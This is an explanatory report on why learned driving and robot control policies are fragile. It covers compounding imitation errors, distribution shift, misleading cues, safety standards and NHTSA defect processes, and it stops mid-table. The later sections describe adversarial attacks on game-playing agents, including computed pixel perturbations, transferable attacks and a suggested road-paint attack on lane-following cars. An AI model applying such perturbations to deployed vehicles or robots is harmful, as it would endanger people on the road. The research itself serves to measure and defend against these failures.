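# Fragile learned control policies and the safety of self-driving cars and robots

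## What a learned control policy is and how it can be fragile

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from its sensor readings. In a thermostat, the rule fits on one line. In a self-driving car or a household robot, it may be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Such a policy is called learned because engineers set those numbers by training the network on data instead of writing the rule by hand. Learned policies now steer driverless taxis, many cars on sale and a growing number of robots.

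Many learned policies are fragile, or brittle, meaning they lose much of their performance after a change that a competent human would hardly notice or would easily handle, such as low sun, a camera mounted at a slightly different angle or an unfamiliar street. A fragile policy does not necessarily cause injuries, because the car may rarely meet the condition, the error may be harmless, or a driver or an automatic backup may correct it in time. How much danger remains is an empirical question, and answering it requires terms from both machine learning and car safety.

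### The control loop

When a learned policy keeps a car in its lane, a camera photographs the road ahead, the policy computes a steering angle from the picture, a motor turns the wheels, and the car moves a little. The camera takes its next picture from the new position, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The simulation study *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) uses policies of this form, which map one camera frame, or a short run of frames, to a steering angle and a throttle setting.

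*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop in general terms. The world has a state, which for the car includes its true position, its speed and the surrounding traffic. The policy receives only an observation of the state (the picture) and returns an action. A transition function, which represents physics and everyone else on the road, turns the state and the action into the next state.

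The policy's action helps determine its next input. If it steers a little too far left, the next picture shows the road from a little too far left. A sound policy steers back, but a fragile one may have had no training pictures from that position, in which case small errors can grow from one step to the next. For this reason, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should judge the whole machine over time. Machine-learning researchers usually score a model on independent samples, where one error doesn't affect the next input.

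In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what its sensors receive next. In an open-loop test, researchers only compare the policy's outputs with a recording of a human driver. The policy's mistakes cannot make the car drift out of its lane, because the sensor data comes from the human's drive.

### How engineers build and train a policy

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides a conventional driving system into five steps. Sensing collects camera, radar and laser data; perception finds lanes and road users in the data; prediction estimates where the road users will go; planning chooses a path; and control turns the path into steering and braking. Programmers can write rules for every step. In a partly learned system, a neural network handles some steps, most often perception, and hand-written code does the rest. Engineers can then trace a fault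 to one module, but an error in one module also affects the modules after it. If perception misreads a traffic light, the planner can work correctly and still choose a path based on the wrong signal. Information is also lost between modules, because perception typically passes on only a labeled box around each object.

An end-to-end system is one network, or a chain of jointly trained networks, that turns sensor input into a planned path or controls. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989, which used a network with 29 hidden units to compute how sharply to turn from a 30 by 32 grid of camera points and an 8 by 32 grid of laser readings. Modern versions often keep separate parts for perception, prediction and planning but train them together towards one goal, as in UniAD, which Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*.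 The newest family is the vision-language-action model, which engineers build by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it to turn camera images and an instruction into actions. Xu and colleagues regard these models as hard to deploy without safeguards, because they can hallucinate and are often too slow for a tight control loop.

Policies are trained in one of two ways, or in both in turn. In imitation learning, the policy copies demonstrations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Engineers record situations *s* and the human's actions *a*, then adjust the policy π to minimise the average of (π(*s*) − *a*)² (Zhu and Zhao, 2021, *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*). The average covers only recorded situations. Good drivers seldom drift to the edge of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how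 to recover from it, and even fewer of near-collisions.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase the total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training includes recovery from mistakes, because the policy makes many of them. But it often takes millions of interactions, and letting a real car learn by crashing would be unsafe, so training usually happens in a simulator that differs from the road. The reward also has to combine safety, comfort, speed and obedience to traffic law in one number. Xu and colleagues report that policies from reinforcement learning may degrade severely when they move to another city, climate or traffic culture. They conclude that imitation gives a good starting point for normal driving but cannot by itself keep a car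 safe once conditions shift.

### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy trained on and those it meets, and inputs from the new conditions are out-of-distribution. The term covers very different events. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by writing one turn of the loop as a product of probabilities:

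p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here *s* is the state, *o* the observation, *a* the action, *s′* the next state and *r* the reward. A shift is a change in at least one factor. The reward matters only during training. The action factor can change without new training, for example if engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip. The remaining factors correspond to changes drivers would recognise.

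- What the sensors deliver can change while the road stays the same, p(o | s). Glare, fog, a dirty lens and a moved camera belong here, and so does night for a policy that trained on daytime pictures. The correct steering angle is what it always was, but the picture that should lead to it looks different.
- How the machine responds can change, p(s′ | s, a). On ice, with worn brakes or under a heavy load, the same command produces a different motion. Sinha and colleagues give the case of a delivery drone whose motors slowly wear out, until its learned model of its own flight becomes dangerously wrong.
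- The situation itself can change: an unusual junction, an animal on the carriageway, a country with more pedestrians. In the formula this appears partly in the scene at the start, p(s), and partly in how other road users react.

Schott and colleagues point out that a disturbed observation does harm only if it changes the action the policy chooses, whereas altered dynamics change the motion directly, whatever the policy chose. Real weather combines these disturbances. Snow covers the lane markings, lengthens the braking distance and makes other people drive oddly, all at once.

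Calling a policy "robust" therefore means little without saying which changes it is robust to. Wibowo and colleagues show in published benchmarks and in small experiments of their own that the ranking of methods depends on which factor changes, and that no method was best throughout. Research also covers these factors unevenly. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most driving research on shifts concerns perception, meaning weather, light and sensors, whereas none of the reinforcement-learning studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped changed the observation. Even the conditions familiar to drivers combine in many ways. *Robustness Is a Function* distinguishes two kinds of scene, four seasons, three kinds of weather, and day from night, which makes 48 combinations without counting other cars or animals.

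A policy can also fail without a distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues observe that a model may do badly on rare inputs because its training set held too few of them. A model may also learn the wrong cue. For example, a household robot that recognises pans partly by the kitchen behind them may fail to recognise one on a sofa.

All of these are natural changes, which arise without anyone intending harm. An adversarial change is one that somebody computes or designs to make the policy fail. Typically, the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input *x* that produces an *x′* with a different network output, f(*x′*) ≠ f(*x*). The change can be invisible to a human, and researchers have also made physical versions, such as patches on road signs. These experiments show that a damaging input exists close to an ordinary one, but they do not estimate how often sun, rain and traffic would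 produce it, and accident risk depends on that frequency.

### Who takes over when the policy fails

The fallback is whatever takes over when the policy fails. Depending on the kind of product, it may be a human, a simpler controller or an automatic stop. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual scale for classifying driving automation.

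Driver assistance (SAE Level 2), such as Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while a human must supervise. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take control at any time, with or without a warning, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. A driverless system (Level 4) does all the driving, and no human is responsible for taking over. The levels depend on the role the design assigns to the driver, not on what the driver actually does, so a Level 2 driver who is reading messages still counts as the supervisor.

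A driverless system drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. Driver assistance features have such a domain too. A narrow domain protects against fragility, since a taxi that stays in the depot during fog cannot misjudge fog. But this works only if a person or some part of the system detects the fog.

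The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, uses the term controllability for the chance that timely reactions will avert harm. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that its controllability classes assume an attentive driver. For a driverless car, they would replace the driver with the vehicle's own fallback, which might stop the car at once, drive it to the shoulder at reduced capability, or switch to duplicate equipment and continue as before. They also distinguish the fallback a car is designed to provide from the fallback that can work in a given situation. For example, pulling over requires a free shoulder, and sun glare that makes the main system fail may weaken the backup as well.

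### From fragility to injury

A newer standard, ISO 21448, deals with harm from systems that do what their specification demands and are still inadequate. Nothing has broken in such a case, which makes it the natural home for fragile policies. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine how the standard breaks risk down. In simplified form the chain has four links:

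1. how often the triggering condition occurs;
2. how often the policy errs when it does;
3. how often the fallback misses the error;
4. how severe the result is.

An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of glare once per 1,000 miles, the policy errs in 1 of 100 such encounters, and the driver misses 1 in 100 of those errors. The car then has one uncaught failure per 10 million miles. With no driver and nothing in the driver's place, it has one per 100,000 miles. If one uncaught failure in ten injures somebody, the supervised car causes an injury every 100 million miles and the unsupervised car causes one every million miles, even though the policy is equally fragile in both.

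The multiplication is only as good as its inputs, and Putze and colleagues criticise the worked example in the standard itself on several counts. Each probability must take the earlier links as given. The driver's miss rate in the illustration has to be the rate *in glare*, just after this kind of error, and the glare that blinds a camera may dazzle a person too. If the driver then misses 1 error in 10, the supervised car has an uncaught failure every million miles. There is also more than one triggering condition. Putze and colleagues therefore sum over all known combinations of condition, error and dangerous event:

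P(harm) ≤ Σ P(condition) · P(error | condition) · P(dangerous event | error, condition) · P(harm | all of these)

The third factor is the chance that the error happens when it can hurt someone, such as when the vehicle crosses the centre line in front of an oncoming car. With fifty conditions like the glare above, each at its original rate, the supervised car has an uncaught failure every 200,000 miles. Adding the rates gives an upper bound, and it covers only the combinations that engineers have identified.

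Their last objection is to treating some factors as facts about the world. Their example is sheets of ice that fall from a truck onto the car behind. A system that prefers highways will follow trucks more often, even though how often a car follows a truck seems to be a matter of traffic. Every link depends on the system, so a figure from one product can't be applied to another without an argument.

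Severity also needs its own measurement, because an average deviation in centimetres doesn't show it. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models under sensor noise, points out that two disturbances with the same average error in the planned path can carry different risk, because the failures from one are concentrated in the severe cases.

Counting accidents instead of relying on the chain requires an enormous number of miles when accidents are rare. Under the usual statistical assumption that failures occur at random at a constant rate, a developer needs about 30 million miles without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per 10 million miles. Those miles may no longer be relevant after any substantial change to the software.

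### How a US defect case proceeds

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how a case usually proceeds. Investigators open a formal case with a preliminary evaluation, in which they request technical data, complaints and incident reports from the manufacturer. If they need more, they move to an engineering analysis and may test vehicles or question competing manufacturers. The legal test is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. Manufacturers usually file a recall before the agency reaches a formal finding, though it can order one. If doubts remain about the recall's scope or remedy, NHTSA can open a recall query. Its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot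 went through all four stages, from preliminary evaluation to recall query.

The agency's ranking of possible defects resembles the chain above. Its generic matrix combines frequency, severity and whether a typical driver would notice the fault. A fault that could kill is marked red from the second of five frequency levels if the driver gets no warning, but only from the fourth if the signs are clear.

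NHTSA investigations are slow. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation, 18 for an engineering analysis and eight for a recall query. According to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA on Deadline Failures*, government auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed the auditors' targets, which were shorter than these. Readers can therefore infer little about the strength of the evidence from the fact that a case has been open for two years.

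### Which evidence measures which link

Researchers, regulators and companies have studied different parts of the chain, mostly without reference to one another. They have done the least direct research on how often triggering conditions occur. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that weather records, crash data and road-maintenance reports exist, but that turning them into the probabilities this calculation needs would require a new kind of statistics.

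| Kind of evidence | What it measures in the chain |
|---|---|
| Theory | How far a policy's errors can grow, under stated assumptions |
| Simulation experiments | How often the policy errs once the experimenter has imposed the condition |
| Robot tests | The same, on physical machines and usually in small numbers |
| Track tests of cars on sale | How often the product errs in a staged condition, and sometimes whether it warns the driver |
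| Investigations of single crashes | How all four links failed together in one event, without a frequency |
| Defect files | Reported failures that the fallback often missed, seldom with a reliable count of the miles driven |
| Crash rates | The product of all four links, without separating fragility from other causes |
| Trials of safeguards | How often the fallback catches or misses an error |

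## Theory: how small errors grow in a control loop

Theorists have tried to bound how much worse a cloned policy performs in a closed loop than its open-loop score on human driving suggests. Their answers range from hardly worse to exponentially worse because they rest on different assumptions, which also determine which cars and robots each answer applies to.

### One mistake can spoil the rest of the drive

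The best-known bound comes from Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as the starting point for a remedy. An expert drives for T steps. On the states the expert visits, the cloned policy picks a different action with probability ε per step, averaged over the drive. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The bound follows from a short argument:

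1. Until its first mistake, the clone is in exactly the states the expert would have visited. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate on the expert's states at that step.
2. After the mistake, the clone may be in a state that nobody demonstrated. Training puts no limit on its errors there, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain.
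3. The extra cost is at most the sum of εₜ · T over all steps. Since the εₜ add up to Tε, the total is T²ε.

With J for the expected total cost, the result is

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Suppose a policy chooses an action ten times a second and errs once in 100,000 steps. An hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the policy would make 0.36 mistakes per hour on average if each one stayed isolated. The bound, which grows with the square of the number of steps, allows almost 13,000 bad steps, more than a third of the drive. (A more careful sum halves this if the error rate is the same throughout.) No proof can remove the square in general, because Ross and Bagnell found problems in which the number of bad steps does grow that way. Driving on a mountain road without a barrier is roughly such a problem, because a car that leaves the road can't return to it.

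### Corrections from the expert

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, supplies the missing demonstrations. Engineers train a first policy on the expert's drives and let it drive. They then ask the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

Ross and colleagues explain why this helps by imagining that the policy drives for a while and then hands over to the expert for the rest of the trip. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement on the states the *policy* visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over right after it. Moving the handover from the start of the trip to the end takes T of these one-step moves, so the extra cost is at most uTε.

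The guarantee depends on u. If the expert can bring the car back within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². On the mountain road, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain cloning. The policy must also be able to fit the enlarged data. If the network is too small to represent both normal driving and recovery, ε stays high however many corrections the expert gives.

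Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A human demonstrated the steering. More laps of human driving did not reduce falls, because the good laps were all alike and contained almost no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors. The same principle applies outside robotics. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, for an unstable plasma, training on the learner's own states reduces the growth of errors from exponential to polynomial. This training is hard to do on public roads because somebody has to let a flawed policy drive into dangerous situations, and a person watching a video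 of the result may not know how they would have steered.

### Why a steering angle is harder to copy than a button press

Plain cloning can avoid the square in T²ε under some conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/p) when it gives the expert's action probability p. They proved that if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the policy uses one network at every step, the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows only in proportion to T, without any corrections. Under the same assumptions, no method that queries the expert can do better in general.

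The proof uses the error rate over whole drives instead of single steps. The chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a drive is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. An error rate measured this way on demonstrations therefore does not grow in deployment. The older bound remains correct when only a policy's per-step error is known.

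Exact agreement with the expert is a workable standard when the action is a discrete choice, such as a chess move, a word or a button press. A steering angle is continuous, so the clone will almost never match the expert exactly; it might choose 3.001 degrees instead of 3.000. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner estimates a smooth function from n examples with an error of about 1/n but has zero probability of hitting the exact value. Judged by exact agreement, such a policy is always wrong. For cars and robots, it is more useful to measure how a small deviation develops over time, which depends on the feedback between policy and machine.

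### A lane-keeping example

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the policy's steering error adds one centimetre at every step:

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + 0.01 m

The factor a multiplies the existing offset at each step. If the policy corrects a tenth of the offset each time, a is 0.9, and the offset settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 m, where the correction balances the new error. If the policy steers slightly the wrong way, so that a is 1.05, the offset after t steps is 0.2 · (1.05ᵗ − 1) m. It reaches about 3.5 m, a lane's width, after 60 steps, which take six seconds at ten steps a second.

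Cutting the steering error from a centimetre to a millimetre shrinks the settled offset from 10 cm to 1 cm when a is 0.9. When a is 1.05, the car still crosses a full lane, but it takes about 106 steps instead of 60.

A policy's score on recorded driving is weak evidence about a. Good drivers stay near the centre, where x is close to zero and the value of a makes little difference. A policy with a = 0.9 and one with a = 1.05 can therefore match the recording equally well.

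### Two worlds that look alike in the demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues formalized this blind spot in a theorem. They assume that the state and action are continuous, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the learner sees n demonstrations but doesn't know the dynamics and cannot experiment. They also assume a strong form of stability, which would seem to make imitation safe. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the controls are left alone and when the expert is in charge.

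The proof uses two possible worlds that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With one free parameter of their construction set to 0.4, the worlds look like this, where p and q are two components of the state, u and v are the controls, and a prime marks the next step:

- World 1: p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u and q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + v
- World 2: p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u and q′ = 0.2q + v

With both controls at zero, both worlds return to rest, but in world 1 this happens only because q pulls p back. The expert demonstrates from starting points where p is zero. In both worlds the expert sets u = −0.6q and v = 0, p stays at zero, and q shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step, so the recordings are identical.

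The clone has to copy u = −0.6q, which cancels the effect of q on p. Because the clone is smooth, its response to a small p is roughly proportional to p, so u ≈ a · p − 0.6q for some number a that the data do not determine. An error in p is then multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in world 1 and by a − 0.9 in world 2. These factors differ by 2.3 whatever a is, so at least one of them has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. At that rate, an error of one millimetre grows to more than four metres in 60 steps. The expert in each world uses the right response for that world, but the same response in the other world would multiply the size of the error by 2.3 at each step.

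The full construction adds a region where the expert's action follows a curve that n examples cannot determine exactly, and the clone's small error there pushes p away from zero. The theorem states that in some world of the family, the deployed error is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can bend. After 100 steps that factor is about 130, and after 200 it is about 17,000. The result applies to every method that learns without further interaction, including reinforcement learning from recorded data, provided the resulting policy is "simple", meaning that it is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state.

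Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a hard case of this kind. During training, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in deployment rose. Random actions did better in the end than any of the learned policies, because the system settles unless the actions disturb it systematically.

### Ways out of the exponential

A less simple policy can avoid this problem. In the example above, it could alternate between the two experts' responses, a = −1.4 and a = 0.9. One of them cancels the error completely, so the error grows by a factor of at most 2.3 before it disappears. A policy with memory could use the effect of its first action to identify which world it is in.

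Robot builders already use two kinds of policy that are not simple in this sense. With action chunking, the policy computes several actions from one observation and executes them all before taking another. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action, so the spread of its actions can differ from state to state. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. They regard these results as preliminary evidence.

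The other way to prevent errors from growing exponentially is to change the training data. If the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path, in every direction, plain cloning suffices, and the amplification is at most proportional to the number of steps. If the machine is unstable when left alone, changing the data is the only way. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in such systems, given enough dimensions, errors can double at every step with any learning method and any policy if the learner sees only the expert's normal behaviour.

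Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues worked out when each remedy is enough in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). If the machine settles by itself, sufficiently long chunks keep the deployed error within a constant factor of the error on demonstrations, however long the task. The chunks can still be short, but the machine has to execute them in full, because predicting several actions and using only the first gives no protection. If the machine doesn't settle by itself, they add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, record the actions the expert intended, and mix these runs with undisturbed ones. The error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and the expert has to provide data only once.

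Their simulation results are consistent with this. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate of a robot arm hanging up a tool, but chunking was disastrous for a simulated running robot, which is unstable without feedback. With noise injection, the running robot performed about as well as it did with DAgger.

A car with its steering wheel held still does not drift back to the centre of its lane, so the guarantee for chunking does not cover a policy that outputs steering angles. A policy that outputs a path for a separate controller to follow may come closer to meeting the guarantee's conditions. Zhang and colleagues make the corresponding argument for robot arms, where a low-level controller moves the gripper to a commanded position and corrects small disturbances on the way. Chunking also delays reactions in traffic. At 50 km/h, a car that executes half a second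 of actions without using new sensor data travels seven metres before it can react to a pedestrian.

Chunking may also succeed in practice for reasons other than the one the theorem gives. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used 90 simulated manipulation tasks to compare chunking with a policy that chooses one action at a time from an observation several steps old. The delayed policy did as well or better. They conclude that acting on old observations reduces compounding errors and also lets the policy copy human demonstrators more closely, because people's actions lag behind what they see. On tasks where delay alone did not explain the gain from chunking, they attribute the rest to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns many time lags at once.

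### Misleading cues

Errors take time to compound, but a cloned policy can also fail at the first step because it learned to rely on the wrong part of the image. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on and largely ignore pedestrians. When the policy drives, the light stays off because the policy hasn't braked, so the car doesn't stop. With the dashboard masked, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

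The cue works just as well in held-out recordings, so ordinary validation cannot reveal that a policy relies on it. De Haan and colleagues cite results from an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V that compared driving policies with and without the car's recent path as an extra input. The policy with the extra input predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision counts varied widely, but this policy did worse on every driving measure.

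A car's recent motion predicts the driver's next action well because people mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a policy that learns from this pattern to repeat the previous action. In a related failure, a policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns to associate being stopped with staying stopped, so the car may never pull away.

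Recent driving networks still have this weakness. In the tests in *CausalVAD* (2026), the error of a planner called VAD-tiny rose sharply when the researchers removed its speed reading or disturbed it heavily. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces the problem to designs that mix the car's own motion with the scene before planning, which makes it easy for the planner to rely on that motion instead of the scene. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a system can reach competitive scores using only its own motion and the navigation instruction, with no view of the road. This is a weakness of the benchmarks as well as the networks, because the human drivers in the recordings usually do continue at about the same speed.

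Causal confusion explains how a change that is irrelevant to driving can alter a policy's action. A new dashboard layout or a reflection in the windscreen does not change the correct steering angle, but it may remove or imitate the cue the policy depends on. Robots have a similar problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites generalist policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, so moving the camera can change their behaviour.

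The direct test is to change only the suspected cue. If someone switches the brake light on by hand, a human driver does not brake. De Haan and colleagues use such interventions to choose the policy that relies on real causes from many policies that each use different inputs. Their method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but they demonstrated it mostly on simple tasks with a planted cue. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes the wider problem as unsolved, since nobody has shown that a fix for one misleading cue works for another. Researchers also disagree about whether this is a separate problem or another form of the distribution shift that a policy's own actions cause.

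### How typical are the hard cases?

A worst-case theorem proves that bad problems exist, but not how common they are. Foster and colleagues write that the instability of plain cloning and the benefits of expert corrections probably do occur in practice, but that current assumptions are too coarse to explain when. In their experiment with a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task after they scaled the rewards to be comparable.

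*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured error growth directly in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, then tracked whether the deviation grew or shrank over the following steps. In most states the trend was too weak or noisy to classify. In the rest, growth was more common than decay, and letting the policy replan from a new observation rarely turned growth into clear decay.

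The rates were modest, however. In human demonstrations, the median was 0.009 per step for moving a can and 0.017 for fitting a nut onto a peg. These rates multiply an error by about 1.01 and 1.02 at each step, compared with 1.05 in the theorem. Goyal also found that most of the growth came early, so extending these rates over a long task would overstate how much errors grow. Robot arms in a simulator seem to fall between the reassuring theorems and the alarming ones. To repeat the measurement for a car, researchers would need a simulator that can replay the same traffic with one steering command slightly altered, and the result would apply only to that policy on those roads.

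The theorems also leave out the natural changes that drivers worry about most, because they compare a policy's error on demonstrations with its error in deployment in the same environment. Fog or a moved camera raises the error rate itself and may change the factor a, by amounts that only experiments can determine.

A fallback can reduce the number of bad steps. If a driver supervises the policy that errs once in 100,000 steps, and always notices a mistake and returns the car to its lane within three seconds, or 30 steps, then each mistake leads to at most 30 bad steps. An hour of driving then has about 11 bad steps on average, instead of up to 13,000. Nearly all of this improvement depends on the driver catching every mistake in time.

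## Simulation experiments on game-playing agents

Theory does not establish how much altering the image a policy receives raises its error rate. Researchers have measured this most often in agents that play video games, because a simulator can repeat a game thousands of times and the score is a ready measure of performance.

The standard agent for Atari games is the deep Q-network (DQN). It receives the last four screens as greyscale images, usually 84 by 84 pixels. For each joystick action *a*, the network estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward after taking that action in state *s*, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

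### The first attacks

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that tiny computed changes to the screen could make game-playing agents perform much worse. They trained agents for four games with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, including DQN. For each pixel, their attack computes whether brightening or darkening it slightly would do more to turn the network away from its preferred action, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in its more harmful direction. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Changes computed against one agent also hurt others trained on the same game, though less, so an attacker did not need access to the target network.

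A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears when a computer stores the picture in that format. An attacker would therefore have to alter the pixel values inside the computer after the camera captures the image. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road surface might confuse a lane-following car in a similar way, but they did not test this.

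*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) studied similar attacks at about the same time and also retrained a network on attacked images. Training against attacks has since become a common defence.

### Small natural changes in five games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested whether simple image changes, chosen without using the agent's network, can break an agent as computed changes can. If they can, the danger exists even without an attacker. The agents were trained with an improved form of DQN to play BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. In each game, Korkmaz rotated, shifted or blurred the picture, tilted its perspective, changed its brightness and contrast, or added compression artefacts. For comparison, she ran a computed attack that searches for the smallest change that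 alters the agent's action. Each result is an average over ten runs.

Because games have different scoring scales, she reports a normalised impact:

impact = (score unchanged − score changed) / (score unchanged − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means that the change did no damage, and 1 means that the agent fell to the minimum score. In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985. The computed attack had an impact of 0.982. The agent scored 2 points with the rotated picture and 15 under the computed attack.

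Across the five games, the natural change had a higher impact than the attack in 24 of 30 comparisons, but many of these differences are too small to be meaningful. In TimePilot, for example, all seven impacts lay between 0.57 and 0.66, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.27. The largest gap was in JamesBond, where the attack had an impact of 0.451 and the natural changes had impacts of 0.635 to 0.913. The attack minimised the size of the change instead of maximising the loss of points, so it was not the most damaging attack possible.

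Korkmaz describes the natural changes as visually imperceptible. She supports this with a computed distance between images that approximates human judgement. By that measure, the natural change was smaller than the attack in 27 of the 30 comparisons. However, she did not ask people whether they could see the changes, and some of the settings look large. In Riverraid, she multiplied every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns everything darker than 115 black on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The rotations and one-pixel shifts are more convincing examples of imperceptible changes.

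### Training against attacks, and its costs

Schott and colleagues describe adversarial training as exposing the agent to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. Some methods do this indirectly, by training the agent on its ordinary objective plus a penalty for sensitivity. Korkmaz tested two of these methods.

The first, SA-DDQN, considers all images *s′* in which no pixel differs from the true image *s* by more than a small amount ε, commonly one grey level. If *a\** is the agent's choice for the true image, the penalty is

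max over *s′* of [ max over *a* ≠ *a\** of Q(*s′*, *a*) − Q(*s′*, *a\**) ]

A positive value means at least one of these images would make the agent change its action. Training pushes the value below zero, down to a chosen margin. The second method, RADIAL, computes an upper and a lower bound on Q for each action over the same set of images. It penalises overlap, where another action's upper bound is above the chosen action's lower bound.

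Training an agent to withstand large attacks can worsen its performance when it is not under attack. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), a RADIAL agent trained on the game RoadRunner with an ε of one grey level scored about 46,000 points without an attack, but as little as 23,000 under the attacks tested. An agent trained with an ε of five grey levels scored about 35,000 with or without an attack. RADIAL and similar methods also failed to learn a reasonable policy in a simple navigation task with continuous positions, according to *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024).

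Korkmaz makes a stronger claim, that adversarial training leaves agents *less* robust to natural changes than ordinary training does. Her direct comparison, which covers BankHeist and Pong, gives these impacts:

| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
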